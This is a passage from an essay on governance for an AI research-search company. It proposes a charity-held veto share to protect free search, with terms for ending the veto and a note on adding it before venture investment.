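For a company like Elicit, a narrow veto seems like the best option. One special share could let a charity such as Ought block any change that ended free search, without giving it a say over hiring, prices for companies or the choice of model. Unlike a 3% stake, the veto wouldn't shrink when the company issued more shares. The charity would need enough money to employ someone who understood the product, and a right to see usage figures and test results. It would also be better for the charity not to own a large stake, because that would give it more to gain from the publisher's offer.

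The veto needs a way to end, or it could lead to a dispute like the one at Ben & Jerry's. If model prices rose and the free plan threatened to bankrupt the company, a charity that refused to limit the plan could destroy the service it was protecting. The charter could let the company limit free searches after an outside accountant had confirmed the losses, and could require both the charity and 80% of shareholders to agree before removing the veto altogether.

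Founders can add these protections themselves before the first investment. After a venture round, the new investors can usually veto changes to the charter, and approving these protections would make their shares less valuable.
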